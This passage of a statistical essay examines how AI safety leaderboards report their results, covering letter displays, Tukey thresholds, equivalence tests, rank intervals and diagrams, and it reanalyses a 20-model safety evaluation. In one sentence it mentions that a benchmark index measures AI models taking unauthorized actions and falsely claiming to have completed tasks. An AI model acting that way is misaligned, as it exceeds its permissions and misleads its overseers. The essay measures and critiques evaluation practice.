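| 11–14 | 70.3%, 69.7%, 68.7%, 67.4% | abcde |
| 15–16 | 65.0%, 64.9% | bcde |
| 17 | 64.2% | cde |
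| 18–19 | 60.8%, 59.5% | de |
| 20 | 52.4% | e |

Every significant difference is between one of the top ten models and one of the bottom six. The four models in between, including Grok 3 and both Mistral models, have every letter because the test could not separate them from any other model. A program that sweeps would leave them with only the letters a and e.

Some boundaries between groups depend on small score differences. Claude Sonnet 4, in second place, has only the letter a, while Nova Premier, 0.4 points behind it, has ab. Sonnet is 21.0 points above the model in 15th place, just over the threshold for a significant difference, and Nova Premier is 20.6 points above that model, just under the threshold. Nova Premier is also 20.7 points above the model in 16th place, but the published scores are too heavily rounded to determine whether that difference is significant. If it is, there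 are 32 significantly different pairs and six letter groups.

The paper describes the models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google as consistently occupying the top tier. These companies did make all of the top ten models. But none of the ten differs significantly from any of the next four, so the pairwise results give no reason to end a tier after tenth place. (A test of the top ten's average against the bottom ten's would be significant in the blocked analysis, even allowing for the fact that the scores themselves suggested the split. That is a statement about two groups of models, which letters can't express.)

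Tiers work far worse for the models than for the domains. A single tier for all 20 models would hide 31 significant differences. The best tier list puts Command R in one tier and the other 19 models in another, but it still misreports 30 pairs. It hides 21 significant differences and separates Command R from nine models that the test could not distinguish from it. No tier list can do better, because the results contain 30 chains, no two of which share a pair.

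Blocking also sharpens the comparison between domains, because the published tests ignored the fact that the same 20 models produced every domain's scores. The smallest significant gap falls from 16.2 to about 13.1 points, and 30 of the 45 pairs now differ instead of 25:

| Domain | Published tests | With models as blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | a | a |
| Malicious Use | ab | ab |
| Hate Speech and Bias | abc | ab |
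| Illegal Activities | abc | abc |
| Self-Harm | abc | bc |
| Copyright Violation | bc | c |
| Child and Animal Abuse | cd | c |
| Sexually Explicit | de | d |
| Unqualified Professional Advice | e | d |
| Privacy and Impersonation | f | e |

Child and Animal Abuse no longer matches Sexually Explicit, so the three tiers listed above no longer separate any matching domains. The first seven domains still overlap too much to divide into exact tiers.

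### What the blocked analysis assumes

The new letters for the models depend on assumptions that the published figures can only partly check.

The ten domains are policies written by one American startup, and Contreras acknowledges that they may reflect a regional or institutional perspective. The analysis nevertheless treats them as a random sample of the kinds of harm that matter. If another company chose quite different domains, the letters may not apply to them.

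The analysis also assumes that the effects are additive, meaning that a hard domain lowers every model's score by the same number of points, apart from random error. This can't be quite right, because twelve models scored 100% in Misinformation, while scores in Sexually Explicit ran from 8.7% to 100%. Models also have different strengths. Grok 3 ranks 13th, but its worst domain score (40.9%) is higher than second-placed Claude Sonnet 4's (31.8%).

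By a rough calculation, with 20 to 25 prompts per domain, chance in the choice of prompts accounts for at most about 61 of the residual mean square of 166. The rest comes mostly from models doing better or worse in particular domains than their averages would predict, typically by about ten points. If the domains are a fair sample, counting this variation as error is right, because a different sample would have favoured different models.

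Tukey's single threshold also assumes sphericity, which means that the difference between two models varies equally from domain to domain for every pair. Two models from the same company probably have similar strengths and weaknesses, so the gap between them will vary less, and a threshold of 20.7 points may be too strict for them. The threshold may be too lenient for two very dissimilar models.

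*Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) deals with this problem in a similar design, with pairs of datasets in place of domains. It calculates an index called the Greenhouse–Geisser epsilon, which is 1 when sphericity holds, and adjusts the p-values if the index is below 0.75. That check would be of little use with ten domains and 20 models, because the estimated index can't exceed 9/19, or about 0.47, and so would fall below 0.75 even if sphericity held.

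Even under the harshest correction this method allows, which treats F as if it had only 1 and 9 degrees of freedom, an F of 6.4 gives a p-value of about 0.03. So the finding that the models differ somewhere doesn't depend on sphericity, but the list of 31 pairs does. That list is better read as an estimate of what a proper analysis would find than as a set of established differences.

Mandujano Reyes recommends checking such results with the Friedman test, which ranks the models within each domain and compares their average ranks, so it doesn't require normally distributed errors. On the exam questions, its results agreed with those of the analysis of variance. The test could be run on Contreras's 200 individual scores, which the paper shows as a heat map, but not on the averages and standard deviations alone.

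### What prompt-by-prompt results would add

Averaging 226 verdicts into ten domain scores throws away most of the detail in the data. With the individual verdicts, an evaluator could compare two models on each prompt instead of treating ten numbers as the entire sample.

It would also be possible to answer a narrower question. A buyer who cares about exactly these ten domains doesn't need to generalise to others, so a model's particular strengths and weaknesses no longer count as error. Only the choice of prompts within each domain does. On the rough estimate above, the standard error of a model's overall score would then be about 2.5 points, and Tukey's smallest significant gap about 12 points. More than 80 of the 190 pairs would differ significantly, compared with 31 in the blocked analysis and none in the published one:

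| Analysis | What counts as error | Smallest significant gap | Significant pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | All variation between a model's domain scores | 40.6 points | 0 |
| Domains as blocks | Variation left after removing domain difficulty | 20.7 points | about 31 |
| These ten domains only | Choice of prompts within each domain | about 12 points | more than 80 |

The third row is the least certain. It is calculated as if the models' errors were independent, although all the models answered the same prompts. Pairing the verdicts would probably lower the threshold further. But many of the prompts are very similar (the copyright domain, for example, has several requests for the full text of a famous work), and grouping them into families would raise the threshold again. Determining which effect is larger would require the individual verdicts.

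Contreras withheld the full set of prompts so that developers can't train their models on it. That is a good reason to keep the wording secret, but the verdicts could still be published. A table with 226 numbered rows and 20 columns of "safe" or "unsafe" would be enough to run every paired test, and labelling each row with its domain and family would make it possible to account for related prompts. The table would not reveal what the prompts say. Stanford AIMS already lists item-level results of this kind for SimpleSafetyTests.

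Even that table would not separate the top six models on this leaderboard. They are within 3.1 points of each other, or about seven prompts out of 226. If one model failed on seven prompts that another handled safely, and the reverse never happened, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.016. That is far too large to be significant after correcting for 190 pairs, so the six models would still share a letter.

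## Does sharing a letter mean that two models are equally safe?

No, a shared letter means only that the test failed to separate the two models. They may be about equally safe, or the benchmark may have had too few prompts, and the letter does not show which. The best-known critic of letter displays is Russell Lenth, the statistician who wrote emmeans, one of the main packages for producing them.

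### Marks for what the test did not find

Lenth objects that letter displays draw attention to the pairs for which the test found no significant difference. A mark in a table normally indicates a result, as an asterisk beside a number usually means that the number is significant. The tests on models A to E found seven significant differences and left three pairs undecided, but the display marks only the undecided pairs, by giving each a shared letter. The emmeans documentation calls these pairs "non-findings" and argues that any visual flag comes across as a finding.

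Lenth has tried to discourage the use of letters. An earlier version of the package listed its letter function as deprecated, according to RDocumentation. Until August 2022, the package printed a note under every display warning that letters can mislead because they show "NON-findings rather than findings", according to Schmidt's *Compact Letter Display (CLD)*. The current, milder note explains that the test could not show means with a common symbol to be different, but that "we also did not show them to be the same."

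Schmidt also quotes Lenth as calling the decision to offer letters "one of my biggest regrets in developing this package". Clay Ford's University of Virginia note on emmeans quotes another post, in which Lenth wrote that "almost anything is better than" a letter display. The emmeans package's own guide to comparisons recommends against letters and deliberately omits an example.

### Is a good caption enough?

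Piepho, whose algorithm produces the letters, defended them in a 2018 article, *Letters in Mean Comparisons: What They Do and Don't Mean*. In the abstract, which Schmidt reproduces, Piepho describes letters as an efficient way to report pairwise comparisons and argues that one unambiguous sentence can explain them. In his caption, he states only that two means with no letter in common are significantly different.

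Piepho is right about the logic. A reader who applies that caption to models A to E will correctly list the seven significant differences and conclude nothing about the other three pairs. Lenth's printed note is compatible with this, but Lenth and Piepho disagree about whether readers will avoid drawing conclusions about those three pairs.

A caption may not stop readers from misinterpreting shared letters. Piepho's abstract contrasts the recommended caption with faulty ones "commonly found in publications". If researchers often misdescribe the letters in their own tables, a buyer who glances at a leaderboard is unlikely to do better. Captions also get lost when people copy a table into a slide or a news story.

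The mistake matters more on a safety leaderboard than in most of the field trials for which people developed letters. A farmer who wrongly treats two wheat varieties as equal may lose some yield, but a hospital that wrongly treats two chatbots as equally safe may deploy the less safe one. In a 2026 chapter, Schmidt considers letters less suitable wherever readers might take a shared letter to mean "equivalent", and a safety leaderboard is a clear case. Such a leaderboard needs Piepho's caption, but the caption probably isn't enough to prevent the mistake.

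### Half a point on either side of the line

Letters also turn every p-value into a yes or a no. Lenth complains, in another remark quoted by Schmidt, that a p-value of 0.051 is treated just like one of 0.987, and 0.049 just like 0.00001. The evaluation of 20 models has examples of all four kinds. These are pairs of domains from the full table of comparisons that Contreras (2025) published in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*:

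| Pair of domains | Gap in safety score | Adjusted p-value | Share a letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Use and Hate Speech | 0.7 points | 1.0 | yes |
| Hate Speech and Child and Animal Abuse | 16.1 points | 0.052 | yes |
| Copyright and Sexually Explicit | 16.6 points | 0.040 | no |
| Misinformation and Privacy | 71.4 points | below 0.001 | no |

The two middle gaps, 16.1 and 16.6 points, differ by less than half a point, or about two verdicts out of 440. Yet the letters group the 16.1-point gap with a gap of 0.7 points and the 16.6-point gap with one of 71.4 points.

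Any rule with a cut-off has the problem of a sharp threshold, and the problem is worse in a ranking. Gray Swan's leaderboard gave different ranks to two models only 0.03 points apart. The sharp threshold is therefore a reason to prefer p-values to letters, but not to prefer ranks to letters. An evaluator can also reduce the problem by listing the pairs near the threshold under the table. The list would be short, because only six of the 45 pairs of domains have an adjusted p-value between 0.01 and 0.10.

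The letters don't show how large a difference is. A reader can subtract one score from another but gets no margin of error for the result. In Contreras's table, the 95% interval for the 16.1-point gap runs from −0.05 to 32.3 points, and the interval for the 16.6-point gap runs from 0.4 to 32.8. Both intervals support nearly the same conclusion, that the true gap could be negligible or more than 30 points.

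Kozak and Powers (2017), in *If not multiple comparisons, then what?*, argue for reporting results this way. They consider the size of a difference more important than its p-value, and suggest looking at how far the near end of the confidence interval is from zero. Their editorial appeared in *Annals of Applied Biology*, which doesn't accept multiple-comparison procedures. Contributors are supposed to compare only the pairs that matter to their question. Kozak and Powers hold up one potato trial as a model. It had 80 means, and therefore 3,160 possible pairs, but the researchers made only ten comparisons and didn't correct for multiple testing.

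That advice suits a researcher with a specific question better than a leaderboard publisher, who can't know which two models a reader is choosing between. It also has a statistical weakness. The potato researchers were interested in the varieties with the most and least of a contaminant, so they could choose their comparisons only after seeing the results. If 20 models were all equally safe, an uncorrected test of the best score against the worst would find a "significant" difference about nine times in ten.

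### How a weak benchmark flatters unsafe models

On a safety leaderboard, readers will tend to treat the letter a as a good grade. A small benchmark gives it to nearly everyone.

Consider first how little a perfect score proves. If a model's true unsafe rate is p, the chance that it gives no unsafe replies to n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to

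3 / n

By the rule of three, a model with no failures on 50 prompts could have a true unsafe rate of up to about 6%. With no failures on 200 prompts, the bound is 1.5%.

The comparison with other models is weaker still. On a leaderboard of 20 models that uses McNemar's exact test and the Bonferroni correction, a significant difference takes at least 13 discordant prompts, whatever the size of the benchmark. A model with 12 failures therefore always shares a letter with a perfect one:

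| Prompts | Upper bound for a model with no failures | Unsafe rate of a model with 12 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 24% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.6% |

On the 50-prompt benchmark, a chatbot that gives unsafe replies to almost a quarter of the prompts shares the letter a with a chatbot that gives none. Noise has the same effect as a small sample, and it is the main reason all 20 models would get an a in Contreras's published analysis.

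If a lettered leaderboard uses too few prompts, every model gets the top letter, which helps all the weaker models. A company with a poor model would therefore have a reason to prefer the smallest benchmark that buyers will accept. A ranked leaderboard doesn't have this particular flaw, because too few prompts make its order partly random, which helps some of the weaker models and hurts some of the safer ones.

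The evaluator can show how weak the evidence is by printing the number of prompts and an upper bound on the unsafe rate beside each letter. Readers are less likely to mistake "a (0 of 50 unsafe; true rate could be up to 6%)" for proof that a model is safe than "a" alone.

### Who should have to prove what?

The ordinary test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a difference, so with no data at all, every model would get the same letter.

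Assuming that two models are equally safe until a test shows a difference is reasonable if a company advertises its model as safer than a competitor's. It is unreasonable if the company claims that its new version is as safe as the old one, or that its cheap model is as safe as its expensive one, because the company could then support the claim by testing badly. Drug regulators don't allow this for generic medicines. The manufacturer has to show that the body absorbs the generic and the original to nearly the same extent, and a trial too small to detect a difference doesn't show that.

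A claim that two models are equally safe should have to meet a similar standard. No finite amount of data can prove that two unsafe rates are exactly equal, but an equivalence test can show that they differ by less than some margin. With too few prompts, the test can't support a claim of equivalence.

### Two one-sided tests

Suppose two models have measured unsafe rates of 5% and 6%, and the evaluator decided beforehand that a difference of less than 3 percentage points would be too small to matter. To show equivalence, the evaluator has to reject both of these hypotheses:

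1. The second model's true unsafe rate is at least 3 points higher than the first's.
2. The second model's true unsafe rate is at least 3 points lower than the first's.

The evaluator runs a one-sided test of each hypothesis at the 5% level, so the method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. If the true difference is 3 points or more, one of the two hypotheses is true, and the evaluator has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to correct for running two tests on one pair.

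There is a shortcut that gives the same answer. Calculate the 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between −3 and +3. (The interval is a 90% one because each test leaves 5% in its own tail.) For two independent samples of n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√( 0.05 × 0.95 / n + 0.06 × 0.94 / n )

which is 1.44 points for n = 500. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.4 points, to either side of the measured difference of 1 point. The table shows what happens with more prompts:

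| Prompts per model | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within 3 points? | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.4 to 3.4 | not shown | no difference found (p = 0.49) |
| 2,000 | −0.2 to 2.2 | shown | no difference found (p = 0.17) |
| 10,000 | 0.5 to 1.5 | shown | significant difference (p = 0.002) |

An ordinary letter display would give the two models a common letter with either 500 or 2,000 prompts, but only the 2,000-prompt benchmark provides good evidence that their unsafe rates are close. With 10,000 prompts, the models are significantly different and also equivalent within the margin, because the difference is real but smaller than the one the evaluator decided to care about. A letter display would then separate the models, and a reader might think the difference matters more than it does.

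The test also gives different results for the two perfect scores above. Suppose two models both have no failures. If one were at least 3 percentage points less safe than the other, its unsafe rate would be at least 3%, and its chance of getting through 50 prompts without a failure could be as high as 22%, so 50 prompts are too few to show equivalence. With 200 prompts the chance is at most 0.2%, which is low enough to show that the models are equivalent to within 3 points.

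Showing equivalence within a small margin requires many prompts. If two models both have a true unsafe rate of 5%, it takes about 900 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 percentage points. For a margin of 1 point it takes about 8,100, because the number of prompts is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Testing both models on the same prompts would usually reduce these numbers.

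Often only one of the two hypotheses matters. A company that replaces a model has to show that the new one isn't much less safe, but it doesn't matter if the new one is much safer. The evaluator can test the first hypothesis alone, which is called a non-inferiority test. In the example, its p-value is 0.08 with 500 prompts and 0.003 with 2,000. emmeans can run this kind of test on every pair and print the p-values in a matrix.

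### Letters for what the test did find

Piepho's algorithm accepts any yes/no matrix, so an evaluator can instead use shared symbols to mark pairs that a test has found equivalent or different. According to its change log, emmeans added two options for this. One produces equivalence sets, in which two entries share a symbol only if a test has shown them to be equivalent within a chosen margin. The other produces significance sets, in which two entries share a symbol only if they differ significantly.

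The emmeans documentation demonstrates both on its simulation with seven treatments, with a margin of 1.0 for equivalence:

| Treatment | True mean | Estimated mean | Equivalence sets | Significance sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15 | 14.6 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 15 | 15.0 | 12 | 2 |
| D | 15 | 15.3 | 2 | 3 |
| G | 16 | 15.3 | 2 | 4 |
| A | 16 | 16.4 | 3 | 1234 |
| F | 17 | 16.6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 19 | 19.3 | 5 | 12345 |

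The digits in the two right-hand columns are unrelated. In the equivalence sets, B and E share a 1, which means the test has shown them to be equivalent. In the significance sets, A and B share a 1, which means they differ significantly.

Treatment F, with only two observations, belonged to two groups in the default display but has its own symbol in the equivalence sets. Sharing a symbol there requires evidence that treatments are close, and two observations are too few to provide it. On a safety leaderboard that used equivalence sets, a model with too few results would similarly stop sharing a letter with the best models.

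In the default display, 11 of the 21 pairs share a symbol. Only four of those 11 are equivalent according to the tests, and the other seven are undecided. The emmeans help page describes an equivalence margin as the better option for anyone who wants to show groups.

A reader needs both columns to tell whether two entries are equivalent, significantly different or undecided. Two entries that share no symbol in the equivalence sets may differ significantly or may be undecided, and the documentation cautions against assuming that they differ significantly. Two entries that share no symbol in the significance sets may be equivalent or undecided.

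The significance sets are also awkward to read, because most people expect a shared symbol to mean similarity. Three letters would cover the seven significant differences among models A to E, with one on A, C and E, one on A, D and E, and one on B, D and E. Model A, the safest, would have two letters, B would have one, and E, the least safe, would have all three. A buyer could not tell from the letters, or from how many each model has, which end of the table is the safe one.

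Equivalence sets have a different weakness when there are many models, because evaluators typically don't correct equivalence tests for the number of pairs, according to the emmeans documentation. The example doesn't correct for it either. Two of the four equivalences in the simulation are narrowly wrong. G's true mean is exactly 1.0 above those of D and E, so it isn't within the margin of either, but its estimate was 0.7 too low by chance.

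On a safety leaderboard, a false claim of equivalence is more dangerous than a false claim of difference, and comparing 190 pairs gives many chances to make one. It is therefore more cautious to correct the equivalence tests as well. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 models, the two models with unsafe rates of 5% and 6% would need about 3,100 prompts each to count as equivalent within 3 points, so 2,000 would no longer be enough.

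### Equivalent models can still form chains

Proven equivalence isn't transitive either. In the simulation, E is proven equivalent to both B and D, but B and D share no symbol. B and D have identical true means, but there was too little data for the test to show that they are close.

More data would have solved that case, but it can't make equivalence transitive in general. If three models are known to have true unsafe rates of 5%, 7% and 9%, and the margin is 3 points, the first is equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first and third are 4 points apart and so are not equivalent. Equivalence is worse than an ordinary match in this respect, because ordinary matches become transitive on a large enough benchmark.

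A company that compares each version of its model only with the one before could miss a gradual decline in safety. If every update raises the unsafe rate by 2.5 percentage points, each can pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. After four updates, the unsafe rate has risen from 5% to 15%, although the company has good evidence that no single update made much difference. The company can avoid this by comparing every version with the same reference model.

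### Justifying a margin

An equivalence test is only as good as its margin, and statistical methods can't determine what that margin should be. The emmeans documentation assumes that "subject-matter considerations" justify its margin of 1.0. For safety, those considerations would have to include how much harm an extra unsafe reply does and how many extra unsafe replies the margin allows.

Whether a margin of 3 points is small depends on the reference model's unsafe rate. If that rate is 40%, an increase to 43% makes little difference. If it is 5%, the margin allows almost 60% more unsafe replies, and at 0.5% it allows almost seven times as many. For very safe models, a ratio may make more sense than a fixed number of points. For example, the new model might have to give fewer than one and a half times as many unsafe replies as the old one. Showing that a very safe model meets this rule takes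 a great many prompts, because the permitted difference is tiny.

The acceptable margin also depends on the kind of harm. A buyer might accept a 3-point increase in replies that give legal advice without a disclaimer, but not in replies that explain how to make a weapon. With a single margin for the average over ten domains, a model could get much worse in one domain if it improved in the others. The most serious domains therefore need their own margins.

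The margin is easier to judge as a number of replies. If a service receives a million requests a month of the kind the benchmark tests, 3 points amount to 30,000 additional unsafe replies a month. This estimate is rough because benchmark prompts are often more provocative than ordinary users' requests, but a regulator can at least discuss whether 30,000 is acceptable.

The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the results. With 500 prompts, the interval in the example ended at 3.4 points, so a margin of 3.5 would have changed the conclusion from "not shown" to "shown" with no new data. The company whose model is being tested has an interest in a wide margin, so it shouldn't set the margin itself. The margin also has to leave room for errors that the interval doesn't include. If the automated judge might favour one model by 2 points, the interval would have to lie within 1 point of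 zero to support a claim of equivalence within 3 points.

The easiest margin to defend is probably one based on a ceiling for the unsafe rate. If a regulator decides that no medical chatbot should give unsafe replies to more than 8% of a certain set of prompts, and the reference model is known to be at 5%, the margin is 3 points. But once there is a ceiling, the evaluator can also test each model against it directly and pass only those whose upper bound is below it. A model with no failures on 50 prompts has an upper bound of about 6%, so it would pass a ceiling of 8% but not one of 5%. With 20 models, this takes 20 tests instead of 190 pairwise comparisons, and no model can pass merely because it resembles another that passed.

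## How do letters compare with rank intervals, tiers, diagrams and full tables?

The ten tests on models A to E can fill several other formats besides letters, and none of them needs new data. Three of these formats fit in a single column:

| Model | Unsafe rate | Letters | Rank interval | Shared rank | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | a | 1–2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 7% | ab | 1–3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 11% | bc | 2–4 | 2 | 2 |
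| D | 14% | c | 3–4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 21% | d | 5 | 5 | 3 |

### Rank intervals

A rank interval runs from the best to the worst place a model could truly hold, given the test results. For M models, its two ends are:

best rank = 1 + number of models significantly safer

worst rank = M − number of models significantly less safe

Only A is significantly safer than C, and only E is significantly less safe, so C can't be first or last and its rank interval is 2–4. Readers can see from the interval how high or low C could rank, whereas with letters they would have to count the models that share no letter with C.

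Rank intervals are worse than letters for comparing two models. The intervals for A (1–2) and C (2–4) overlap at second place, although the two models differ significantly. A could be second if B is really the safest, and C could be second if B is really less safe than C, but A and C can't both be second. Each interval describes one model alone, so the intervals don't show this. The intervals for B and D also overlap despite a significant difference, so a reader who treats overlap as inconclusive would find only five of the seven significant differences.

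The problem is much worse on a longer leaderboard. These are the rank intervals for the 20 models in Contreras's evaluation, from the analysis that treats domains as blocks:

| Position by score | Letters | Rank interval | Shared rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a | 1–14 | 1 |
| 3–5 | ab | 1–16 | 1 |
| 6 | abc | 1–17 | 1 |
| 7–10 | abcd | 1–19 | 1 |
| 11–14 | abcde | 1–20 | 1 |
| 15–16 | bcde | 3–20 | 3 |
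| 17 | cde | 6–20 | 6 |
| 18–19 | de | 7–20 | 7 |
| 20 | e | 11–20 | 11 |

All 20 rank intervals include places 11 to 14, so a reader who looks for gaps between them would miss all of the roughly 31 significant differences. But the interval "1–14" beside Claude Haiku 3.5 makes clear how uncertain its first place is, which the letter "a" does not.

A reader can sometimes work out the missing pairs from the rank intervals. A's worst rank is 2, so three models are significantly less safe than A. If the same minimum gap in scores is significant for every pair, these must be the three models with the worst scores, C, D and E. This doesn't work when standard errors are unequal. Model P (4.0% unsafe) differed significantly from its compressed version Q (7.0%) but not from the unrelated model R (7.2%). P's interval of 1–2 shows that one model is significantly less safe than P, but a reader would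 wrongly guess R, which has the worst score.

### What rank intervals guarantee

A rank interval can miss the true rank only if a test has produced a false finding. If every model found to be safer than C really is safer, C's true rank can't be better than the top of its interval. Likewise, if every model found to be less safe than C really is less safe, C's true rank can't be worse than the bottom. Undetected differences only make the interval wider. Tukey's procedure limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, so there is at least a 95% chance that all five intervals contain the true ranks.

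Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use a weaker guarantee to get narrower intervals. For each model, their algorithm does the following:

1. Test whether each of the other M − 1 models is better, with one-sided paired t-tests.
2. Apply Holm's correction to these tests at half of alpha, and count the models found to be better.
3. Test whether each of the others is worse, apply the same correction, and count those.
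4. Calculate the two ends of the interval from the two counts.

The correction covers only one model's comparisons. With 20 models, that means 19 comparisons instead of 190, so the first threshold is ten times as large as Holm's first threshold for all pairs. But the 95% guarantee applies to each interval separately, so on a board of 20 models, an average of one interval could be wrong.

That is fine for a buyer who had one model in mind before seeing the results, but not for anyone who looks up whichever model came first, because a top score is more likely than most to be partly due to luck. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that their guarantee doesn't support choosing a model after ranking. Ackerman and colleagues use a method based on Tukey's procedure to calculate intervals that cover all the models at once.

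#### Why resampling fails when models are tied

A common shortcut is to bootstrap the results, rank the models in each new sample, and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini compared these bootstrap intervals with their own in simulations of 10 and 30 models, with targets from 90% to 98%. The figures are the average share of intervals that contained the true rank:

| | No ties | Some models truly tied |
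|---|---|---|
| **Holm-based intervals** | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| **Bootstrap intervals** | 98.4% | 66.1% |

With 30 models, some of them tied, and a target of 95%, the bootstrap intervals were right only about 57% of the time.

Suppose ten models are equally safe. Each could rank anywhere from first to tenth, so the right rank interval for each is 1–10. One will happen to score best, and it will keep ranking near the top in bootstrap samples drawn from its lucky results, so its bootstrap interval will be too narrow.

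Near-ties are likely on a safety leaderboard, where several of the best models may almost never fail. Ackerman and colleagues also plot bootstrapped ranks, and suggest that users can take these as assurance that the top-scoring system is probably the best. The simulations are a good reason not to rely on that assurance if the leading systems might be tied.

### Predicting the rank on a new task

A model's rank on one task may not reliably predict its rank on another, so Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate a prediction interval meant to contain a model's true rank on an untested task. They find the model's rank interval on each existing task, sort the lower and upper ends separately, and discard a fixed share of the extremes.

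They tried this with 44 models and 51 datasets from TabArena, a benchmark for machine-learning models that make predictions from tabular data. At their settings, the prediction interval runs from the 13th-smallest lower end to the 39th-smallest upper end. It is only guaranteed to contain the true rank on a new dataset at least 45% of the time, although coverage in their simulations at the same setting averaged between 69% and 99%, depending on the conditions.

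One version of KNN, a simple method that copies the answers of similar examples, has a better overall score than five other models. But according to the prediction intervals, every version of KNN belongs at the bottom of the table.

Two of the best models, CAT and RealMLP, have the same prediction interval for different reasons. CAT's rank is uncertain on most datasets, while RealMLP's is often precise but changes from one dataset to another. More data per dataset would narrow CAT's interval but might not narrow RealMLP's much, so a reader needs the separate intervals for each dataset to tell why a prediction interval is wide.

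On MMLU, the exam benchmark, they compared 15 language models on 57 subjects. The intervals separated the models into clear groups in high school macroeconomics but overlapped almost completely in abstract algebra, so the abstract algebra ranking meant very little. They also built prediction intervals from 47 subjects and tested them on the other ten. Coverage averaged at least 45% for every model, as promised.

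Few safety leaderboards have enough tasks for a strong guarantee. With 95% intervals on each task, the method's guarantee is at most about 62% for HELM Safety's five benchmarks and 77% for Contreras's ten domains. A 90% guarantee requires at least 39 tasks. The method also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is doubtful if the next task is a kind of attack that didn't exist when the benchmark was built.

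### Shared ranks

Some leaderboards publish only the better end of the rank interval. To rank a model on MASK, a test of whether models are honest, Scale Labs counts the models that are significantly better and adds 1. It calls one model significantly better than another if their 95% intervals don't overlap.

This way of counting gives models A to E ranks of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. E is fifth because four models beat it, and no model is fourth. When one threshold applies to all pairs, two models with the same rank never differ significantly. But two models with different ranks may not differ significantly either. B is first, C second and D third, although the tests found no significant difference between C and B or between C and D. A reader used to sports tables would probably assume that a lower place means a worse result.

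An older table on Scale Labs' Fortress page fits the MASK rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (12.96 ± 2.34) and o3 (16.01 ± 2.68) share first place. Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking (18.06 ± 2.71) is second because its interval starts at 15.35, above 15.30, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ends.

The September 2026 list on the same page doesn't follow the rule. A model with a risk score of 14.79 ± 2.49 is eighth, but only two models have intervals entirely below its own, so the rule would make it third. From eighth place down, each new rank equals the previous rank plus the number of models tied at that previous rank, as in a list of tiers. Oddly, this places a model with a score of 17.04 ± 2.48 eighth, ahead of one with a slightly better score, 17.00 ± 2.42, which is sixteenth.

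#### Best case or worst case?

Publishing only the best possible rank favors models that the benchmark can't measure well, since every model would be first if there were no data. In the table for Contreras's evaluation, 14 of the 20 models share first place, including four that are not significantly safer than any other model.

An evaluator could publish each model's worst possible rank instead. Models A to E would then rank 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and with no data every model would rank last. A company could no longer improve its model's rank by having it tested on too few prompts. This seems a better default for safety, though it penalizes new models with few results. Publishing both the best and worst possible ranks avoids the choice.

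#### Arena's rank spread

Arena shows each model's best and worst rank as its "rank spread". A model's best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose score intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which repeats the mistake about A and C. In a table that Neuhof and Benjamini calculated from Arena's votes, o3 has a rank spread of 2–7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 4–8, so Arena would call them tied. But o3's score interval (1,076 to 1,089) is entirely above Gemini 2.5 Flash's (1,058 to 1,070).

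The spreads are fairly reliable as intervals for one model at a time. The Holm-based method gives the same interval for 23 of the 45 models in that table, a wider one for 21 and a narrower one for the other. The difference is usually only a place or two. Arena's methods now matter for safety too, because it launched an "Alignment Index" on 8 October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The index measures failures such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims to have completed a task.

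#### The probability of being best

Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* describes a leaderboard of 27 models that lists each model's expected rank and its probability of being the best. These figures include information that letters omit. For models A and B, the letters show only that the test could not separate them. If the 6-point threshold for A to E comes from Tukey's procedure with many prompts, each unsafe rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A simple Bayesian calculation then gives A a 91% chance of being the safest model and B about 9%.

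For a buyer who has to choose between A and B today, a 91% probability that A is safer is more useful than a shared letter. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if A and B were equally safe, a gap of at least 3 points would still occur by chance about one time in six. The probability also doesn't measure how much safer A is, and it could be 91% even if the difference were trivial.

### Diagrams

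#### Bars over groups

In 2006, the computer scientist Janez Demšar proposed the critical difference diagram for comparing machine-learning methods on many datasets. It shows each method's average rank across the datasets as a point on a scale. A bar joins any group of methods whose average ranks are all within a critical difference of each other:

CD = q × √( M(M + 1) / (12N) )

M is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and q is the multiplier from Tukey's procedure. For 20 models and ten domains, as in Contreras's evaluation, the critical difference is about 9.4, so two models' average ranks would have to differ by almost half the length of the table to be told apart.

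The same kind of diagram works for scores. This is how it looks for the unsafe rates of A to E:

```
4%    7%      11%   14%           21%
A     B       C     D             E
-------
      ---------
              -------
```

The bars work like the underlines in old textbooks, but the models are spaced according to their scores. For these five models, the diagram is arguably better than letters because it contains the same test results and also shows that E is far behind. It gets harder to read as the number of bars grows, and Contreras's 20 models would need five bars, each covering at least ten models. Like underlines, the bars can also misrepresent the test results when standard errors are unequal.

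Average ranks ignore how large the differences are. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 18 distinct ways of condensing a language model's internal activations into a single vector. The widely used default, which keeps only the last token, had an average detection score of 0.764, compared with 0.780 for the top method. Yet its average rank was 13.1 out of 18, because many methods scored slightly higher. The critical difference was 8.1 ranks, and 77 pairs of methods differed significantly, though many of those pairs involved a few clearly weak methods. On a safety benchmark, average ranks could instead hide a large difference, because a model that is slightly safer than the others in nine domains and disastrous in the tenth would have an excellent average rank.

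#### Lists of groups

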